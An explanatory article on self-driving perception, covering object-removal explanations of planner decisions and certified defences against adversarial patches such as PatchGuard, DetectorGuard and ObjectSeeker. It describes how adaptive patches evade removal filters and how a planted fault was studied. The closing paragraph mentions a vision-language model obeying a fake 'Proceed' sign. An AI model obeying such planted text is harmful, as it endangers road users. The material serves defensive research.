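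Removing objects in pairs would reveal that the two pedestrians affect the decision, but a scene with 30 objects has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Adding each object by itself to an empty road takes fewer tests, and either pedestrian alone then makes the car stop. This applies the idea behind the search for sufficient input subsets to objects instead of pixels.

However, removing objects can change the planner's output even when those objects were irrelevant. Roelofs and colleagues asked five people per scene to mark every road user that influenced a self-driving car in recorded real traffic, and treated the rest as irrelevant. On average, 13% of road users were relevant. The researchers then deleted the irrelevant ones and ran several models that predict the car's future path. The prediction error changed by 25% to 38% of its original average, counting both increases and decreases,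 although the correct path should have stayed the same.

Across all models, deleting the relevant road users changed the output by an average of 0.145 metres. Deleting every irrelevant one changed it by almost as much, 0.131 metres, but the change was only 0.051 metres when the researchers deleted just as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones. The larger deletion may have had more effect because nearly empty scenes were rare in training, or because the models partly use other vehicles to work out where the road is. Removing a large group can therefore change the output even if no object in the group influenced the original decision. These models forecast motion and do not control a car, but a planner trained on busy streets could well behave the same way.

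### An object can be relevant for the wrong reason

R measures whether an object changed the plan, not whether it should have. Gerstenecker and colleagues show the difference with a construction site in the car's lane. When they removed the cones behind the warning sign, PlanT 2.0 planned to drive on as if the lane were clear, so it had been reacting to the cones and not to the sign. A removal test would mark the cones as relevant, which seems reasonable because they block the lane.

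The fault appeared only when the researchers moved the construction site. PlanT 2.0 swerved in the same way when the site was in the opposite lane or beside the road. It had learned to react to cones the same way regardless of where they were, probably because construction sites in the training data varied so little. A cone 30 cm wide and 70 cm high, 30 metres away, would fill roughly 0.03% of a 1920 by 1080 frame with a 60-degree field of view. A camera-based planner that reacted the same way would therefore swerve because of a very small part of its image.

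An object can also fail to affect the driving decision when it should. In four scenes with an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic, Gerstenecker's team turned the car slightly, as if it had started to overtake. Once the angle reached about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although oncoming vehicles still blocked the way. The program that PlanT 2.0 imitates pulls out only when the road is free, so the network had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that the way was clear. Removing an oncoming vehicle at that point would probably change the plan little, and the vehicle's low relevance would be a warning sign of this error.

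Both papers used simulated scenes in which the planner received correct information about every object. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect their findings to apply to camera-based planners in CARLA, because most of the faults come from the training data, but they are less sure about driving outside the simulator. Tests on lists of objects also can't show why a detector reported an object. If removing a "stop sign" from the list makes the car drive on, the engineer still needs a saliency map or a masked image to tell whether the detection came from a sign, a billboard or a patch.

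### Changing objects in a photograph

A planner that receives only sensor data has no list of objects to edit. For LAV, a driving model that uses lidar, Gupta's team instead removed vehicles by deleting all lidar points inside their boxes. In one scene, deleting a truck made the model slow down. The researchers attribute this to an error in the model's prediction. Another possible cause is the gap in the lidar points behind the truck, where it had blocked the laser, which may have looked unlike any real road.

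For camera images, Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, use a generative network that can redraw a street scene with one object changed. Instead of removing every object in turn, their method searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision:

1. An encoder describes the photograph as up to 40 "blobs". Each has a position, size, shape and angle, and a list of numbers for its appearance.
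2. The software adjusts the blobs until the generator's image closely resembles the photograph and produces similar values inside the decision network.
3. It then changes the blobs again to minimise

total = decision error + λ × change in the blobs

The decision error is low when the network gives the opposite answer, for example "stop" instead of "don't stop". A higher λ keeps the new image closer to the original. The size of the change is the sum of all absolute differences, which favours changing a few blobs over changing many slightly. The user can also restrict the search to one object, or let it change appearance but not position.

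Zemni's team applied the method to networks that predict from real street photographs whether a car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. They found that both the distance to the car in front and its brake lights affected the decisions about moving forward and stopping. In one scene, adding another vehicle with its brake lights on was enough to make the network output "stop", which the researchers had not expected. Removing a vehicle would have shown only that it mattered, without separating the effect of its lights from that of its position.

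The edited images also helped people find a planted fault. The researchers trained a network so that cars on the left could affect its decision about turning right. Of the 20 people who saw edited images alongside the originals, 65% mentioned the left side when describing what the network did. None of the 20 people who saw only the originals and the network's decisions mentioned it. The first group correctly predicted 70% of the network's decisions on new images, compared with 52.5% for the second group.

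But the comparison starts from a reconstruction, which may have lost details of the photograph. The images measured 512 by 256 pixels, so a traffic light that fills 0.039% of the frame would cover about 50 pixels, and the 40 blobs may not include one for it. If the reconstruction changes the light's colour or blurs it out, the search explains a decision about a slightly different scene. An engineer should first check that the network gives the same answer, with similar confidence, for the photograph and the reconstruction.

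The search can also change parts of the image that the user doesn't notice. Moving a car may alter the road texture around it. The software follows the decision network's gradients, as a patch attack does, so a faint pattern could contribute to the new decision even though the generator is meant to keep the changes realistic. Raising λ reduces unwanted changes, but the search then fails more often to reverse the decision.

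With a low λ, the method succeeded in nearly 100% of cases. Zemni and colleagues present this as a strength because the method can offer an explanation in almost any situation. It also means that finding an explanation is weak evidence of a fault. Moving a car into the lane should reverse a correct "move forward" decision, so the method would produce many such images even for a network that works perfectly. Someone still has to judge whether the change should have affected the decision, and seven of the 20 people who saw the edited images did not mention the planted fault.

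## Limiting the influence of any one small region

Removing objects or masking pixels can show that one small region of the image decided a network's output. A designer might then want to prevent any small region from doing so, but the car must still stop for a red light, which is also a small region of the image.

In the earlier example of a classifier with 49 cells, the true class has a score of 2 in 47 cells, and a patch gives the false class a score of 60 in the other two, so the false class wins with an average of 2.45 to 1.92. If the network caps every local score at 10, the false class averages only 2 × 10 / 49 = 0.41, and the true class wins with the same 1.92 as before. Under this cap, the patch would need to control at least nine cells to win, since its total of 9 × 10 would then exceed the true class's total of 40 × 2 from the remaining cells.

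Now suppose the two cells with a score of 60 contain a real red light, and the other 47 each give "no light" a score of 2. The arithmetic is the same, so the cap that defeats the patch also makes the network miss the light.

Driving systems avoid the worst of this problem. A detector scores each location separately, so a distant traffic light doesn't have to outweigh the rest of the frame, and in a tight crop the light fills most of the cells. But the problem remains within the crop, because reading the light's colour depends on one lamp and reading a speed limit sign depends on one digit.

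### How PatchGuard masks suspicious evidence

A cap also fails if the patch reaches many cells. With 20 cells at the limit of 10, the false class would have a total of 200 and the true class 58. PatchGuard, the defence that Xiang and colleagues built after measuring why patches work, therefore first limits how many cells a patch can reach. It then removes suspicious evidence instead of capping it:

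1. Use a network with small receptive fields. The main version uses BagNet-17, which replaces some of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so that each cell depends on only 17 by 17 pixels.
2. Calculate the width of the block of cells that a patch could affect. For a patch p pixels wide, a receptive field r pixels wide and a stride s, this is (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up.
3. For each class, set negative local logits to zero, slide a window of that size over the grid and find the position with the most evidence for the class.
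4. Mask that window, add up the remaining evidence for each class, and choose the class with the highest total.

A patch covering 3% of a 224 by 224 image is about 39 pixels wide. With BagNet-17's stride of 8, the window is 7 cells wide and covers 49 of the 676 cells, or 7%. For ResNet-50, the same formula gives a window 17 cells wide, but the whole grid is only 7 cells wide, so the mask would remove everything.

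In the 49-cell example, a window of two cells removes both scores of 60 and leaves the false class with a total of zero. The true class also loses two cells but still has a total of 90.

### Why no patch can change a certified result

Certified robustness means there is a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change a given output. PatchGuard's proof compares the most evidence there can be for a false class with the least there can be for the true class when a patch is present.

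Let t be the evidence for a false class outside the patch's window, and e the evidence the patch creates inside it. The mask removes an amount e′, so the false class ends with

t + e − e′

PatchGuard always masks the window with the most evidence, so e′ is at least as large as e. If the mask covers the patch, it removes everything the patch added. If it lands elsewhere or only overlaps the patch, the masked window held at least as much evidence as the patch. In every case, the false class ends with t or less, so the attacker gains nothing overall by keeping the false evidence weak enough to escape the mask.

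The attacker can weaken the true class most by reducing its evidence inside the patch's window to zero. The mask then also removes the true class's strongest remaining window. PatchGuard certifies an image if the true class still has more evidence than every false class, wherever the patch is placed. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker designs the pattern, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the whole defence.

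The table applies this to two invented images, each with 49 cells, using windows of two neighbouring cells. The strongest false class has a value of 0.5 in every cell, so t is 47 × 0.5 = 23.5.

| Evidence for the true class | Left on a clean image | Left in the worst case | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in each of the 49 cells | 94 | 90 | Yes |
| 20 in each of four cells in a row, 0 elsewhere | 40 | 0 | No |

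PatchGuard classifies both clean images correctly but can certify only the first, because in the second a patch can hide half the evidence and the mask removes the rest. A digit on a sign is much more like the second image.

### What the guarantee cost in 2020

The table gives PatchGuard's results with BagNet-17. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds wherever one square patch is placed in the image.

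| Dataset and patch size | Ordinary accuracy, undefended ResNet | Ordinary accuracy, PatchGuard | Certified accuracy, PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 1% of pixels | 99.6% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| ImageNette, 3% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet, 1% | 76.1% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 76.1% | 54.1% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 97.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

Most of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes from the small receptive fields. BagNet-17 without a defence reaches only 56.5% on ImageNet, so masking lowers its accuracy by another one or two points. Masking also takes little time. PatchGuard took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.8 for ResNet-50.

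Capping alone gives a much weaker guarantee. Clipped BagNet, an earlier defence that compresses every local logit into a range from −1 to 1, had almost the same ordinary accuracy on ImageNette as masking (94.9%) but certified only 45.9% of images against a patch covering 3% of the image. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the false evidence that capping leaves in the total. They had also trained their own network to make certification easier, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of masking alone.

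These results come from photographs in which the object is usually large. Masking a block of 8 by 8 cells anywhere on an ImageNette image lowered BagNet-17's average accuracy only from 95.9% to 95.7%. The method works because the remaining cells still show most of the object.

### When the mask hides the digit

Traffic signs don't have that redundancy. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser, a later defence that masks parts of the input image, so it works with any classifier. At least one of its masks fully covers the patch, wherever the patch is. PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier gives the correct label under every combination of two masks.

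With normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the test images in GTSRB, the German sign collection. A mask large enough to cover the patch can also hide the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. After the networks were trained to handle masked images, certified accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%. Against actual adversarial patches, accuracy rose from 72.8–74.6% to 80.9–85.7%. Accuracy against actual patches is higher than certified accuracy because an attack uses particular patches, while certification must allow for every possible one.

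This is a large improvement on data that matters for driving, but training can't help when a mask hides the only difference between two signs. If a mask hides the first digit of a 40 sign and an 80 sign, the two images may be identical. The network must then give both the same label, so PatchCleanser can't certify both. Smaller masks would leave more of the digit visible, but they would protect only against smaller patches. The test also used images of single signs, so it doesn't cover finding a sign in a frame.

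Certified detection instead guarantees only that the system will give a warning for every harmful patched version of a certified image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which can certify two kinds of image that earlier certified detection methods couldn't. The classifier misreads the first kind even without a patch, and it gives different labels to masked versions of the second. The second kind should be common among signs, since hiding a digit can easily change the label. A warning lets the car slow down or use a speed limit from its map, but it doesn't provide the correct reading of the sign.

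### DetectorGuard looks for objects without a box

A detector can't simply add up evidence over the whole image, because it has to return many boxes. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, solved part of this problem by running a second network beside an ordinary detector. The second network has small receptive fields and no negative local scores, as in PatchGuard. It examines one window of the feature map after another and marks the places where there seems to be an object of any class. The software then compares these marks with the detector's boxes:

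- If a box covers the marks, the software keeps the box.
- If there is a box but no marks, it also keeps the box, because the second network often misses real objects.
- If there is a cluster of marks but no box, it raises an alarm, since a patch may have hidden the object.

For a certified object, the system guarantees that it will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover the label. Xiang and Mittal argue that a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still stop. For signs, where the label matters, they suggest passing each box to a separate robust classifier, which brings back the problem of the hidden digit.

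On the driving dataset KITTI, the defence lowered YOLOv4's average precision only from 93.1% to 92.4%. Against a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, it certified 30.6% of objects when the patch was far from the object, 10.9% when it was close and 2.1% when it was on the object.

With two graphics processors, DetectorGuard took 56.2 milliseconds per KITTI image (about 18 frames per second), compared with 55.8 milliseconds for the detector alone. That speed is usable, but the system raised a false alarm on 1.7% of clean images. At 18 frames per second, that would be about one false alarm every three seconds if they were evenly spread. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control back to the driver when it detects an attack. Handing back control that often would be impractical, and it would be impossible in a car without a driver.

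### ObjectSeeker covers half of the image at a time

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) avoids alarms by covering large parts of the image before detection. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. This makes 120 runs, plus one on the full image.

Any line that divides the image without crossing the patch leaves one side free of it. If enough of the object lies on that side, the detector can find the object there, and the patch can't affect that result because its pixels are removed before the network processes the image. The method therefore also suits networks with attention, in which a visible patch could influence every other region.

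The many runs produce duplicate boxes. The software deletes a box from a half image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the full image, and merges the others. An attacker could try to use a false box to delete a good one, but the false box must then cover much of the object. Suppose an object has an area of 1,000 pixels, and the good box covers 600 pixels, 50 of them outside the object. A false box that deletes the good box must contain more than 360 of its pixels. At most 50 of those pixels lie outside the object, so the false box still covers more than 310 pixels of the object, or 31%.

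The next table compares the two defences on KITTI, using one square patch that covers 1% of the image. "Far" means more than 10% of the image's width and height away from the object.

| Defence and detector | Average precision, without → with defence | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch close | Certified, patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | 93.2% → 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
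| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | 93.2% → 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin | 89.5% → 89.4% | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

ObjectSeeker's results are much better, and it also guarantees the correct class. But the main test counts an object as detected if the final box covers any part of it, and the researchers acknowledge that the box could cover the whole image. Such a detection might be enough to make a car brake, but not for its planner to locate the pedestrian. A version that guarantees an IoU of at least 0.5 certified 48.3% of objects in VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and only against patches far from the object.

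Patches on the object remain the hardest case and are also the easiest for someone with a sticker to arrange. In a 1920 by 1080 pixel frame, a 1% patch measures 144 by 144 pixels, 26 times the area of the 20 by 40 pixel traffic light from the first example. It could cover the light completely, and no detector could then find it. A smaller sticker on the lit lamp is a similar problem, because any mask that removes the sticker also removes the lamp's colour. The KITTI test included only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so the results don't measure performance on lights or signs.

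The better guarantee makes detection slower. With 10 lines in each direction and images 1,280 pixels wide, ObjectSeeker took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor and 117 on eight. Halving the image width reduced the time on eight processors to 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames per second, and barely changed the certified share for distant patches (58.4% instead of 58.8%). These speeds are for VOC, while the KITTI results used 30 lines. Shrinking the images would also do more harm on the road, where many important objects are only a few pixels wide.

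DetectorGuard therefore ran at a nearly usable speed on driving images, but its guarantee is weak. ObjectSeeker has a stronger guarantee on driving images, but it reached a usable speed only on everyday photographs, with eight processors. Xiang and colleagues suggest running ObjectSeeker on only some frames. A tracker could carry the results through the frames in between, although the proof wouldn't apply to them.

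### Removing patches, and attackers who expect it

Many defences come without a proof. Zheng and colleagues sort them into three types: those that locate and remove the patch, those that rely on known properties of patches, and those that use generative models.

A removal program may stop a patch designed only to fool the detector, but an attacker who knows about the program can design a patch that fools both. In the 49-cell example, suppose a filter deletes every local score above 50. It stops a patch that produces two scores of 60, but an attacker who knows the limit can produce two scores of 48 instead. The false class then averages 96 / 49 = 1.96 and still beats the true class at 1.92. This attack does not work against PatchGuard's mask, which removes the strongest window whether or not its scores look unusual.

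Two early defences, Digital Watermark and Local Gradient Smoothing, failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Digital Watermark tried to detect and remove the patch, while Local Gradient Smoothing smoothed suspicious regions so that the patch would lose its effect. Their failure led other researchers to develop the first certified defence against patches. The ObjectSeeker paper reports that many other defences for classifiers failed in the same way, and the 2026 traffic-sign study still describes such failures as routine. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) shows that the problem extends to real objects, since one set of patterned clothes defeated several defences.

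A high score after patch removal is therefore good evidence of protection only against attackers who don't expect the defence. That protection may still be useful in a production car, since many existing stickers weren't designed for its software. But an engineer should also measure how often the program removes something real. A lit signal lamp is a small, bright region with strong local evidence, and a program that mistook it for a patch and removed it would cause the kind of detection error it was meant to prevent.

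### Errors outside the guarantees

Zheng and colleagues point out that a certificate applies to a stated number of patches as well as a stated size. PatchGuard's proof and ObjectSeeker's main results assume a single patch, but the stickers that hid stop signs from YOLOv2 in 2018 were two separate rectangles. ObjectSeeker can mask two regions at once, but this needs far more runs of the detector. In a small test with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, it certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object and 5.1% when they were on it.

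DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker also protect only against patches that hide objects. A patch on an empty wall can still make the detector report a stop sign, because both systems keep the ordinary detector's boxes. Xiang and Mittal propose checking each box with a second classifier and deleting those it classifies as background, but their proof doesn't cover this step.

The proofs cover only some natural errors. They allow any pixels inside the patch, so they also apply to a small leaf or a little dirt on a sign. They don't apply when the network uses the wrong evidence in an unaltered image. Certification shows that a small change can't alter the output, but a wrong output can be as stable as a correct one. Certification may also favour networks that rely on the background, because a mask is less likely to hide trees or sky spread over many cells than a single digit. Ensembles and input dropout,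 which make networks need more pixels, have the same weakness. Testing networks on signs with unfamiliar backgrounds, before and after mask-aware training, would show whether this happens in practice.

Capping a region's influence or masking it cannot separate fake signs from genuine ones when the network reads the text on both correctly. If a vision-language model follows a fake sign with the word "Proceed", the image contains no abnormal pattern to remove. Masking the sign would show that it changed the decision, but masking a genuine road-closure notice would show the same.
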